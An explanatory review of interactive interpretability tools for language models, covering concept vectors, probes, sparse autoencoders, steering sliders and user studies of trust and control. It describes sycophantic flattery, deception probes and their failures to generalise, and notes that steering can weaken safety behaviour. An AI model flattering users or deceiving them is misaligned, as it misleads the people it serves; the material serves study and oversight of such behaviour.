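# Interactive tools for understanding and steering AI models: interfaces, concept editing and user studies

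## What does it mean to inspect and edit a model's concepts?

Interactive interpretability tools let people inspect part of what an AI model computes on the way to an answer, and often let them change it and see how the answer changes. They combine interface design with interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Most of these tools work with concepts, meaning properties that a person can name, such as "sycophantic" or "striped chest", and that a model represents internally.

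A chatbot might have a panel beside the chat window with a gauge and a slider. The gauge shows how sycophantic the model's internal state is, where sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. When a user describes a plan to quit a job and open a café, the gauge rises and the model replies with warm praise. The user then lowers the slider and asks for a new reply to the same message, and this time the model mentions the cost of rent.

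Researchers have built the parts of this tool, though rarely all in one place. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, put a live chart of six traits, including sycophancy, next to a chat window and updated it after every message, but users could not change the traits through it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, describe a prototype that can score a conversation for sycophancy and produce two replies to the same prompt, an ordinary one and one with the concept adjusted by a chosen amount. Their experiments tried to make candid replies sycophantic, so they did not test turning sycophancy down, as in the café example. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) provides better support for that use, reporting that sycophancy fell in two language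 models when the researchers pushed them towards critical roles such as a skeptic or a judge. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant with no special instructions agreed with users' stated views 71.7% to 79.9% of the time, on questions where an assistant indifferent to those views would score about 50%.

### Where the concepts are

While a neural network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which aren't labelled with the concepts they represent. To find sycophancy among them, a researcher can record the activations while the model gives sycophantic answers, record them again while it gives honest ones, and take the difference between the two averages. The result is a concept vector, a direction in the space of activations along which the concept becomes stronger or weaker. The gauge in the example displays a reading, which is roughly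 how far the current activations lie along that direction. Readings can also come from a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a concept from activations. Steering pushes the activations along the concept vector while the model writes.

Karny and Baez's team takes its reading at the last word of the user's message, before the reply begins. They argue that this can detect what the text doesn't show, since a model may give in to a user's bias without using flattering phrases. The argument holds only if the reading is faithful, meaning that it matches what drives the model's behaviour. An unfaithful reading is worse than none because it gives the user a reason to stop paying attention.

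Finding a concept vector starts with choosing a concept to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds features without that choice. It is a second network, trained to represent the model's activations using a few active units, called features, from a very large dictionary. Many features match something a person would recognise, and researchers give them short text labels. The dictionaries are now so large that helping people search them is a design problem of its own. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) presents a map-like browser, Concept Explorer, because ranked lists and similarity searches give little sense of the whole dictionary. A label usually summarises the texts on which a feature is active, so it may describe when the feature is active but not what it causes, according to the full title of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026).

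Researchers find vectors and features in a model that has already been trained, whereas a concept bottleneck model has its concepts built in. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to grade arthritis from knee x-rays in two steps. The network first predicts ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then computes the grade from those ten values alone. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that value, and the network must use her correction when it recomputes the grade. The drawback is that developers need training x-rays on which people have already marked the concepts as well as the grade.

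### Inspecting, editing and rewording

Inspecting a concept means looking at its reading. This doesn't change the model's computation, though the user may write a different next message after seeing the reading.

Editing a concept means changing its value inside the model while keeping the input the same. Koh and colleagues explicitly say that setting "bone spur" to absent shows how the model's grade depends on its own estimate of that concept, not what would happen to a patient if a surgeon removed the spur.

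People already try to steer models by changing the prompt. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who counter flattery with custom instructions, including one who told it to challenge faulty reasoning. A prompt can ask for anything, while an edit can change only the concepts that have a control. But a prompt affects any given concept indirectly, so its effect is hard to predict. An instruction to be critical might lower sycophancy, raise rudeness, or do both, and users can't always tell which from the reply alone.

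A user could hardly tell from a control's appearance which of these actions it performs. *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (2026) describes a box of physical sliders for five personality dimensions, such as vibrancy and neuroticism. Moving one makes a second language model, GPT-4o, rewrite the chatbot's reply in a different style, without changing the first model's activations. The slider in *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), which runs from -100 to 100 at the bottom of a chat window, does steer the model's activations. So do the sliders in *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), a writing tool for adjusting the style of a draft. The difference matters a great deal for what people learn about a model, since only the sliders that edit activations give them evidence about the model's own concepts.

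### Why an edit might teach more than an explanation

In the café example, the gauge is high and the reply is full of praise. Sycophancy may have produced the praise, or the plan may be sound and the praise honest, with the gauge responding to any kind of agreement. Flattery and honest agreement both echo the user, and Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check whether their sycophancy probes confuse the two. Watching the gauge for longer won't show which explanation is right. Asking the chatbot won't help much either, because language models often give convincing but spurious accounts of their own reasoning, as Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*.

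The user can test whether sycophancy caused the praise by keeping the message the same, lowering the concept with the slider, and comparing the replies. If the praise remains, sycophancy was probably not its source. If the praise disappears, that explanation gains some support. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) describes the same before-and-after comparison as a way for researchers to evaluate what a feature causes.

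TalkTuner, a dashboard built by Chen and Wu's team, displays a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets the user change each one. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its estimate of the user to low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. The edit showed that the estimate could change the facts the user was given, which a static display of the estimate would not have shown.

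People edit a model's concepts to correct the system or to experiment with it. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research centre, describes TalkTuner's sliders as a way to do both. A user whose gender the chatbot has guessed wrongly can correct the value and continue the conversation, while a user curious about bias can set it wrong on purpose. The correction may improve the answer without teaching the user anything, whereas the experiment may teach the user something even if the answer gets no better.

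Older research supports the idea that people learn from this sort of tinkering. A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves and why, and people build it from feedback that connects their actions to the system's responses. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) drew design rules from this in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. Users should be able to undo any change, because this encourages them to experiment. They should also see even the small effects of each change, because they build their mental model over many rounds, most of which have no large effect.

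Still, a single comparison is weak evidence, because many chatbots vary their replies anyway, and a hard push on the activations can wreck the text along with the concept. The gauge that displays a concept and the slider that changes it may also use different vectors. Chen and colleagues trained one set of probes to read the user's attributes and another to change them, because the second set steered better. Bajwa and Poesio found that, for each of the three behaviours they tested, the direction that detected it best was not the one that steered it best. Moving the slider therefore tests the slider's vector, and the user learns about the gauge only to the extent that both vectors represent the same concept. Mallavarapu and Gu sensibly treat every slider as a hypothesis, and they provide sample texts, a view of what changed in the draft, and a reset button so that the writer can check whether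 the label is accurate.

### Four outcomes that studies often run together

Developers tend to say that their tools make AI more transparent and give people more control. That statement combines four separate claims, and a tool can succeed on one and fail on the rest.

The claim about understanding is that people end up with a more accurate mental model. Kulesza and Burnett's team ties mental models to prediction, which makes the claim testable against something other than participants' opinions. Researchers can measure simulatability by asking people to predict a model's output on inputs they have not seen it answer. They can also ask people to rate the model's behaviour and compare the ratings with a reference measurement; the gap is the calibration error.

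Studies need to measure decisions separately from understanding. A radiologist might understand a model very well and still grade knees no more accurately with it than without it. She might also grade them better by copying a good model that she does not understand. To measure decisions, a study needs people to do a task that has a right answer. Koh and Nguyen's team showed that correcting a network's concepts improves its accuracy, but they simulated the corrections from existing labels. No radiologist had to notice a mistake, so the result shows how much corrections could improve accuracy but leaves open how much a real doctor would improve it.

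Control is the ability to get the output one wants. A user can have it without understanding the model, just as most people can drive a car without being able to explain what the gearbox does. Control is also easy to confuse with the feeling of control. Participants in Chen and Wu's study reported feeling more in control. This is a useful finding about the users, but it doesn't measure whether the output came closer to what they wanted or how much effort that took.

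Trust is the outcome that needs the most suspicion, because more of it is good only if the model deserves it, and a persuasive display can raise trust in a bad model as easily as in a good one. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested an earlier version of their trait chart on people designing their own chatbots, and found that it raised trust without changing how they revised their designs. Pataranutaporn, interviewed for MIT Media Lab's *3 Questions* (2026), took this as a sign that transparency alone is not enough. That seems right, and if trust rises while nothing else changes, the tool may even have made its users less careful.

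The evidence for these outcomes differs in both kind and strength. Studies measure trust and the sense of control with questionnaires, which are easy to run, so almost any study can report them. Measuring understanding requires a faithful reference measurement, and showing better decisions requires tasks with known answers and, for medical tools, participants who are expensive to recruit. A positive result on one outcome should not substitute for a missing result on another.

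### Who uses these tools

Members of the public use chatbots without training in how they work. Chen and Wu's team built TalkTuner for lay users because, they argued, existing tools for analysing a model's behaviour require too much time and expertise. Lay users usually have no independent way to check a reading. If a gauge shows sycophancy at 70%, they can compare it only with the reply. Studies of lay users also tend to reach only some of this group. Most of TalkTuner's 19 participants, for example, came from science or technology backgrounds.

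Domain experts, such as doctors or bird specialists, may know little about the model, but they can check a concept directly. The radiologist can look at the x-ray and see whether the bone spur is there, so when she edits the concept, she is correcting a factual error. Similarly, a writer using DimSteer can judge as well as anyone whether her own draft has become too formal.

Specialists, who build models or look for their faults, will put up with a much rougher interface. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEfarer, a tool that runs inside a programming notebook and lists each feature with the classifier's error rate when that feature is active. Participants in the study had half an hour with a model that sorts news articles, and their tasks included identifying which features went with its mistakes. A specialist can investigate a puzzling feature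 that would only distract someone who wanted advice about a café.

### Origins

The idea that ordinary users should be able to see and correct a learning system is older than chatbots. Interactive machine learning, a phrase popularised by Fails and colleagues, let people use quick rounds of correction and retraining to improve a system that divides pictures into regions, but such systems mostly stayed black boxes. In 2010 *Explanatory Debugging*, by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, proposed that the system and its user explain things to each other. Five years later Kulesza and colleagues put this into practice in EluciDebug, which resembled an email client. It showed which words had led it to file a message under hockey or baseball, and let the user adjust their importance. Those words were the system's inputs, and the next step was to let people edit something between the input and the answer.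 Models that passed through named concepts had existed since at least 2009, for recognising faces and animals, until ordinary neural networks overtook them in accuracy. Koh and Nguyen's team revived the design in 2020 with accuracy close to that of standard networks. With chatbots, researchers faced the question of what to do with models that had not been built around concepts. *The System Model and the User Model*, by Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), argued that AI systems should have dashboards for their internal state, as cars have fuel gauges, but acknowledged that none of this had been tested. TalkTuner followed in 2024, the same year that the company Goodfire published its work on steering the language model Llama 3 through sparse autoencoder features.

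## How does a concept reading reach the screen?

A score such as "30% empathetic" on a chatbot's trait chart depends on a long series of choices, and other language models make several of them. Karny and colleagues describe each step behind their chart of six traits for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose a model they could run themselves because they needed to record its activations during a conversation.

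### Building a trait vector

The team first had a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, write five pairs of system prompts for each trait. A system prompt is the standing instruction a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. One prompt in each pair instructed the model to show the trait, and the other to show its opposite. For empathy, one prompt instructed the model to answer with compassion and genuine care, and the other to stick to facts and treat the person's feelings as irrelevant. Claude also wrote 40 elicitation questions per trait, meant to bring out the trait or its absence, such as how to support a close friend who has just lost a job.

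Llama then generated answers to all 40 questions under each of the ten prompts, for a total of 400 responses per trait. The team saved the activations from each layer as Llama generated each response.

Models don't always follow instructions, so a third model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how strongly each response expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. The team kept responses to the positive prompts if they scored at least 50 and responses to the negative prompts if they scored at most 50, and discarded refusals. The first attempt gave poor results for toxicity and sycophancy, partly because Llama refused too often and GPT-4.1-mini misclassified responses. The team then generated five responses for each combination of prompt and question, and replaced GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-4.1.

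Some evidence suggests that people agree with this sort of judge. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), two human raters each agreed with GPT-4.1-mini about 91% of the time. But they compared only pairs of texts that the model had rated far apart, one below 20 and the other above 70. A filter with its cut-off at 50 also has to sort the texts rated in between, where agreement is probably lower.

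The team averaged the activations over each remaining response, then subtracted the average for the negative prompts from the average for the positive prompts to get the trait vector. If activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and the average was (4, 2) for empathetic responses and (2, 2) for unempathetic ones, the trait vector would be (2, 0).

### From activations to a percentage

During a conversation, the team computes a score from the trait vector v and the current activations a:

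s = (a·v) / ||v||²

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in a and v and adds up the results. The bottom is the squared length of v. With a = (3, 1) and v = (2, 0), the dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6 and the squared length is 4, so s = 1.5. This means the activations extend 1.5 times the length of the trait vector in its direction. The second number in a has no effect because the second number in v is 0. Measuring in multiples of v makes traits easier to compare when their vectors have different lengths.

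The activations come from the last token (a word or part of a word) of the user's message, just before Llama begins its reply. Llama processes text from left to right, so these activations can reflect the whole conversation up to that point. Karny's team argues that averaging over the earlier text would give some parts of the conversation the wrong weight. Using the last token also lets the chart update before the reply appears. However, the team built the vector from activations recorded while Llama was generating text, and applies it when Llama has only processed the user's message. The method therefore assumes that the vector represents the same thing in both cases.

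Raw scores still aren't comparable across traits, since 0.5 could be high for toxicity and ordinary for empathy. To find a realistic range for each trait, the team wrote prompts that pushed the trait to its extremes and simulated 12-turn conversations, with the user's messages in ten random orders. The interface divides a positive score by the highest score from these simulations and a negative score by the lowest, and caps the result at 1. If the highest score were 3, the 1.5 above would become 50%. That figure is a share of the simulated maximum, not the probability that the reply will be empathetic.

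The chart then gives each half of the scale its own label. A rescaled score of 0.3 appears as 30% "empathetic", and −0.3 appears as 30% "unempathetic". The label depends on where zero falls, but the formula doesn't ensure that zero lies midway between the two groups of responses. In the invented example, the average unempathetic response would score 1 and the average empathetic one 2. The midpoint is 1.5, but the chart would label both averages "empathetic" because they are above zero. Real scores fall on both sides of zero, so the problem is unlikely to be this severe, but a small positive reading is weak evidence that the model leans towards empathy.

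### What the validation tested

The team checked its scores by asking Claude for system prompts that express a trait at a stated level, such as empathy at 3 out of 10. It then used R² to measure how closely the scores followed the requested levels. R² is the share of the variation in scores that a straight-line relationship with the level explains, and a value of 1 is a perfect fit.

The earlier study, Karny and colleagues' *Neural Transparency*, used the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and 25 test prompts per trait. R² was 0.34 for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.73 to 0.90 for the other five traits. The team also noticed that shorter prompts produced stronger scores even when the meaning was the same. The 2026 study used 100 test prompts per trait, all kept to three sentences, and R² reached at least 0.90 for all six traits on Llama-3.1-8B.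 This is a large improvement, but the team chose the layer with the highest R² on the same data, which probably inflates the figures a little.

The result shows that the score rises with the trait level requested in a prompt. Three people, one of them an author, also rated 60 of the test prompts, but not Llama's replies, and their ratings differed from the requested levels by about one point out of ten on average. Nobody tested whether the scores match how independent judges see the replies, and Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their automated steps need checking against human ratings. A misplaced zero wouldn't show up in R² either, because adding the same amount to every score leaves R² unchanged.

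This gap affects how to interpret disagreements between the chart and its users. One participant in the 2026 user study asked for advice on making friends, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy, but the chatbot's empathy score was negative on every turn. The researchers treat the participant's rating as mistaken, even though they agree that the replies read as supportive. The concept reading could just as well be wrong.

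There is a similar doubt about the sycophancy score. In simulated conversations with an ordinary assistant, messages designed to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, while those designed to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either Llama's replies mostly didn't become sycophantic or the score is insensitive to sycophancy, and only an independent assessment of the replies could determine which.

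### Trained probes

TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows a chatbot's estimate of its user, gets its readings from probes. Training a probe requires examples with known answers, such as conversations labelled by the user's age group. Training gives each of the model's activations a weight, so that the weighted sum separates one group of examples from another. Bajwa and Poesio trace the method to Alain and Bengio, who used it on image-recognition networks to predict the class of a picture.

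Probes usually need more data than trait vectors, but the amount depends on the concept. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) compared probes for high-stakes situations, harmful replies and instruction following. Training on one kind of high-stakes conversation carried over almost fully to other kinds, while training for instruction following carried over least. A developer would therefore do better to collect many kinds of conversation than many examples of one kind.

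The main danger is that a probe will use any difference between its two groups of examples, including accidental ones. Bajwa and Poesio cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes trained to recognise true statements failed on simple negations, which suggests that the probes had learned something that merely accompanied truth in the training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained deception probes on role-play and tested them on other settings such as insider trading. A probe restricted to 8 to 15 well-chosen components of the activations did nearly as well as one trained on the new setting. So the role-play data contained the useful information, but the researchers needed labelled examples from the new setting to find it. Trait vectors have the same problem, since a vector for empathy would partly measure informality if the empathetic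 responses also happened to be more informal.

Probes can also react more to a message's wording than to its meaning. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that only sounded harmful. A question about how to kill a frozen program could be flagged this way. The cut-off between safe and harmful also didn't transfer between datasets, so an interface that turns a gauge red above a fixed value may raise false alarms with a new group of users.

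Even a probe that detects its target almost perfectly may not predict what the model will do. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models chains of arithmetic with errors in the context. Their probes found the errors with near-perfect accuracy but did not predict whether the final answer would be right. If an interface showed such a probe's reading as a warning, a user would naturally take it to mean that the final answer was wrong.

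### Features that need labels

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers need only activations from a large body of text. The autoencoder rewrites each set of activations x as a sum:

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

Each feature has a fixed direction v and a strength f that changes with the input, while b is a constant. A feature's reading is its strength. Training penalises errors in the sum and the total strength of the features, so typically fewer than 1% of them are active at once.

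To name a feature, researchers usually collect the snippets of text on which it is most active, mark the active words, and ask a language model what the snippets have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, publishes such labels. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses much the same procedure and sensibly treats its labels as aids for the reader, not definitive names.

People can't check the labels for a whole dictionary, so researchers have another language model score them. In a detection test, the scorer gets a label and several texts, and picks out the texts that should activate the feature. In a fuzzing test, it judges whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature. In a simulation test, it predicts how active the feature will be on every word, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real values.

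These scores are unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. It measured the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features, where 1 means all of it and anything below 0.5 counts as poor. For simulation scores, this share was 0.86 and 0.93 on the two models tested when only the wording of the labels changed, but it fell to about zero with a new random sample of example texts. Average scores hardly moved, so anyone looking only at averages would miss the problem. But the ten best features under one sample had no reliable overlap with the ten best under another, so a developer who uses label scores to pick features for a dashboard may be choosing largely by luck.

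### How a plausible label goes wrong

A label can fit a feature's strongest examples and still miss much of what activates it. Suppose a feature is most active in recipes but also responds, more weakly, to chemistry instructions. If all the top snippets are recipes, "cooking" will seem to fit, and a user who sees that label appear during a chemistry question will be confused. Human checkers can make the same mistake if they see the same snippets. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), for instance, ranked each feature's examples by peak activation and kept at most 12 for annotation.

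Labels can also be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested labels by having a language model write new texts from each one and checking whether the feature became active. Neuronpedia's label for one feature mentioned coding syntax and web development, but a sentence about editing an HTML page did not activate it, while a sentence about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. On a 100-point measure of how well a label guides the writing of texts that activate its feature, Neuronpedia's default labels scored 21 and 28 at the two layers tested in the model Gemma-2-9B. GPT-5's labels scored 39 and 49, so a better labelling model helps a good deal. He and colleagues' own method scored 46 and 55, though they had trained it to produce labels that activate their features.

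A feature with an accurate label can still miss part of its concept. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found five overlapping features for coffee in one autoencoder, including one with "wine and coffee" in its label that barely responded to any of the coffee phrases in the test. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found two features with similar directions, one active on "they" and the other on "he/she". A dashboard that displayed only one feature from such a group could show zero even when the concept was present.

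*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for classifying these failures. For each feature, it shows an expert 20 texts, taken evenly from four levels of activation, along with labels from three language models and their scores. The expert first looks for pairs of features that split one concept arbitrarily, then judges whether the labels for each remaining feature are adequate. If not, the expert decides whether the labels missed a pattern in the spelling or grammar, the labels missed the context, or the feature is noisy and has no pattern to find.

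Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours using DECODE on 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B. One noticed a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The labels didn't mention this exception. Each researcher judged fewer than 110 features fully by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. In the final results, 45% to 51% of features had adequate labels and 43% to 46% were noisy. The exact proportions are unreliable because the classifier's judgments agreed poorly with a reference set that one of the authors had labelled with help from a language model. Still, all three researchers found that noise, which better wording in a label can't fix, was by far the most common failure.

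Automatic scores alone were much worse at finding that noise. When Kim and colleagues replaced the researchers with fixed score thresholds, the procedure flagged 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and classified 58% of them as well-explained. In their sessions, the researchers recognised 67% to 87% of the noisy features.

Plausible labels influenced the researchers too. One of them read the machine-written labels before the example texts, and later had to reverse three judgments as a result. The other two looked at the texts first and avoided this. One of those two also asked for a text box, which DECODE lacked, to test whether a typed sentence activated the feature.

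## What changes in the model when a user edits a concept?

When a user moves a steering slider, the software adds a multiple of a concept vector to the model's activations while the model is running. The usual form of the rule, which *SAEScientist-Bench* also uses, is:

h ← h + αd

Here h is the set of activations at one layer, d is the direction of the concept, and α is the strength the user has chosen. A positive α moves the activations towards the concept, and a negative α moves them away from it. The model's weights stay the same, so returning the slider to zero restores the original model. However, any replies the model wrote while steered stay in the conversation and can still influence its later replies.

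In the invented example from the previous section, the activations were (3, 1), the empathy vector was (2, 0) and the score was 1.5. Moving the slider to −0.5 adds −0.5 × (2, 0) = (−1, 0), which gives (2, 1). The score falls to (2 × 2 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 1.0.

Adding α times a vector to the model's activations always changes the score for that vector by exactly α, even if the vector is a string of random numbers. So if a gauge and a slider use the same vector at the same layer, the gauge will drop when the user lowers the slider, whatever the vector means. The drop shows only that the software works, and evidence about the concept has to come from the model's reply.

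### From one layer to the next word

The next layer now receives (2, 1) instead of (3, 1). Suppose this layer keeps the first number and adds half of it to the second. Without the edit it produces (3, 2.5), and with the edit it produces (2, 2). The edit now affects both numbers, although the empathy vector changed only the first. A real model has dozens of layers, each far more complicated than this one, so nobody can work out the effect of an edit from the vector alone.

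After the last layer, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose a reply to someone who has lost a job can begin only with "Sorry" or "First". Without the edit, "Sorry" scores 3 and "First" scores 2.5, which gives "Sorry" a 62% chance. With the edit, the two scores are equal, so each word has a 50% chance.

If the model picks "First", that word becomes part of the input for choosing the next one, and the reply may turn into a list of job-hunting tips. A small shift in probability can therefore change a whole reply. The software also usually repeats the edit at every token, though studies differ on which tokens they include. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* applied its edits to the user's message and to the reply, so they could also affect how the model interpreted the question. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders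 with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) steered only while the model was generating text.

### Adding, scaling and fixing

Adding a vector is the simplest edit, but software can also multiply the concept's current value or fix it at a chosen one. The difference shows up when the concept is absent to begin with:

| Edit | Score was 1.5 | Score was 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Add −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
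| Multiply by 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Fix at 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Adding a positive or negative amount to a concept's value shifts it by that amount every time, even when there is nothing left to remove. Multiplying the value leaves an absent concept unchanged, so it can gently reduce a concept but can't introduce one. Fixing the value overrides the model's own estimate, as when a radiologist sets a bone spur to "absent" in a concept bottleneck model. These edits could all look identical on a slider, even though reducing a concept relative to the model's estimate is different from setting it to an exact amount.

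A sparse autoencoder's features never add up exactly to the original activations. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use a standard solution, which is to store the error before the edit and add it back afterwards. Suppose the activations are (3, 1) and the features add up to (2.8, 1.1), so the error is (0.2, −0.1). If one feature has a strength of 2 and the direction (1, 0), setting its strength to 1 changes the sum to (1.8, 1.1). Adding the error back gives (2, 1), and the model continues from there.

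If the error were not added back, the model would continue from (1.8, 1.1), and the user would see the effects of the edit mixed with those of the autoencoder's errors. These errors could change the reply even if the user hadn't moved a slider. With the error restored, the result is exactly what the steering rule gives for α = 1 − 2 = −1. Setting a feature to a fixed value is therefore the same as adding its direction, except that the amount added depends on how active the feature already was.

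### How far a slider can go

If α is too small, the probabilities shift slightly and the model mostly writes what it would have written anyway, while too large an α makes the text break down, typically into repetition. The useful settings lie in between, but the value of α alone gives little indication of how strong an edit will be, because activation lengths differ between models. In the steering-grid study, the average length was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. A change of 10 units is therefore more than a quarter of the length of Llama's activations and less than 1% of Qwen's. An interface that offers the same slider for several models needs a different scale for each.

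Breakdown is also easy to miss. At a strength of +500 on one Qwen feature, the usual automatic check, which looks for very short replies and for words or characters repeated in a row, flagged nothing. Only 12 of 96 replies passed a stricter test for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, down from 89 before the edit. Many of the failed replies reused sentences about pondering "the nature of self-examination", so someone who read only the first line might have thought the slider was working well.

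*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for a wider usable range. Ordinary autoencoders treat each token separately, and many of their features are tied to particular words or bits of grammar. Pushing such a feature hard tends to make the model repeat the same word. The researchers trained a fifth of their features to stay similar from one token to the next and to differ between unrelated texts, which favours features for topics. They then steered Gemma-2-2B with 30 features, had a language model judge whether each text contained the concept and still made sense, and checked the grades by hand.

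The temporal features gave better combinations of the two than ordinary features did. They took effect at lower strengths and kept changing the text's meaning at high ones, whereas ordinary features needed precise tuning. This suits a slider, since users can't be expected to hunt for one narrow setting. But Gemma-2-2B is a small model, and an average over 30 features is little guide to how the worst slider on a panel would behave.

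As another remedy, Jedryszek and Crook penalised large weights while training the autoencoder. On Pythia-70M, a tiny language model, the share of texts in which steering moved the output towards the feature's label rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. They tested only one strength, so the result doesn't show whether the usable range became wider. The penalty also left only 1,699 usable features out of 16,384. Of the 300 they sampled, they excluded 115 that had no valid label. Counting those as failures would lower the success rate from 13.0% to 8%.

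Edits that look harmless one at a time can cause side effects in combination. The steering-grid study tested three Qwen features: philosophy of mind, statements about being an AI, and wonder. Lowering any one of them to −500 left recipes and repair instructions intact, but lowering all three together produced a tomato soup recipe with the right layout and meaningless codes in place of ingredients. Such codes appeared in 7 of 72 replies, and in none of the 360 replies when the researchers lowered other sets of three features by the same total amount, though some of those sets damaged the text in other ways. Three edits are also stronger in total than one, and on Llama this seemed to explain most of the extra damage from lowering three features together. An interface with several sliders therefore has to limit their combined strength. Steering can also compromise a model's safety behaviour,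 which could be more serious than garbled text.

### Why a label may not predict the effect

A feature's label usually describes when the feature is active, but a sparse autoencoder has one set of weights for detecting the feature and another for the direction that an edit uses. Even if the two match well, the edit may have little effect on later layers, so strengthening a feature that reliably activates on a topic may not make the model write about that topic.

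The philosophy feature in Qwen was active when the model answered open questions, such as what fascinated it, by talking about consciousness and existence. With the feature raised to +500, none of that vocabulary appeared in 45 replies about soup, engines and flat tyres. At +1000, the words appeared in 25 of the 45, but the variety of vocabulary fell to 39% of its normal level. Lowering the feature to −1000 cut the share of answers to open questions that used those words from 93% to 9%. The label is therefore partly right. Qwen seems to rely on the feature when it talks about philosophy, but adding the feature at a moderate strength doesn't make the model bring the subject up.

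Two other features in the study had effects that their labels did not suggest. In Gemma, one feature was labelled as statements about being an AI and comparisons with humans. Lowering this feature to −200 reduced such disclaimers from 97% of replies to 61%, as the label would suggest, but it also made the model call itself "we" in every reply, up from 6%. The text stayed fluent. In Qwen, raising the feature labelled as an AI disclaimer had the opposite effect to the one a user would expect. Disclaimers fell from 87.5% of replies at zero to 34.4% at +500, as the model shifted to a contemplative voice.

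These are individual cases, and the study does not estimate how common they are. A check of 50 Qwen features found no other clear example of a second voice, although Qwen's text was already deteriorating at the strengths where one might have appeared.

Features that detect a concept well often steer the model poorly. The steering-grid study cites work by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who found that features that respond strongly to a concept are rarely the ones that produce it. SAEScientist-Bench tested ten AI agents on finding the best feature for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax forms, in dictionaries of 131,072 features. The best agent's features scored 92.91 out of 100 at separating texts with the concept from texts without it, close to the 98.92 for features chosen by experts. On steering, the best agent scored 31.47 and the experts' features scored 57.75.

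A feature's label score barely predicts how well the feature steers the model. In Jedryszek and Crook's experiment, the correlation between the two was 0.06 with ordinary training and 0.14 with their penalty, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even the higher correlation is far too weak for choosing sliders by label score. Developers who want a reliable label for a control need to change the feature and read what the model writes.

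### Steering compared with prompting

The effort of editing a concept needs a justification, because a user can simply ask for a more critical reply. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was the first large comparison of concept editing and prompting. It took its concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features, with 500 for each of four layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The test was whether each method could get Gemma to include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept.

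A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a method that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence still scores low if its answers ignore the instruction or aren't fluent. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

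Prompting outperformed every steering method, and finetuning (further training of the model on examples) came second. A new method from Wu and colleagues, which trains one vector both to detect a concept and to steer towards it, was competitive with these two, but sparse autoencoders were not. On a separate test of concept detection in text, the simple difference between two averages was among the best methods, and sparse autoencoders again fell behind. The results suggest that this difference, the easiest concept vector to make, is well suited to a gauge for detecting concepts, but that most users who want to add a concept to a reply would do better to type a request.

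Two features of the benchmark affect how conclusive this result is. First, including a named topic is about the easiest thing to request in words, and Jørgensen and Hansen point out that Gemma had been trained to follow instructions. Second, the labels may have put the autoencoders at a disadvantage. Other methods learned each concept from 144 examples written to fit the label or contrast with it, whereas the autoencoder had to use whichever feature had that label, even if the label was wrong.

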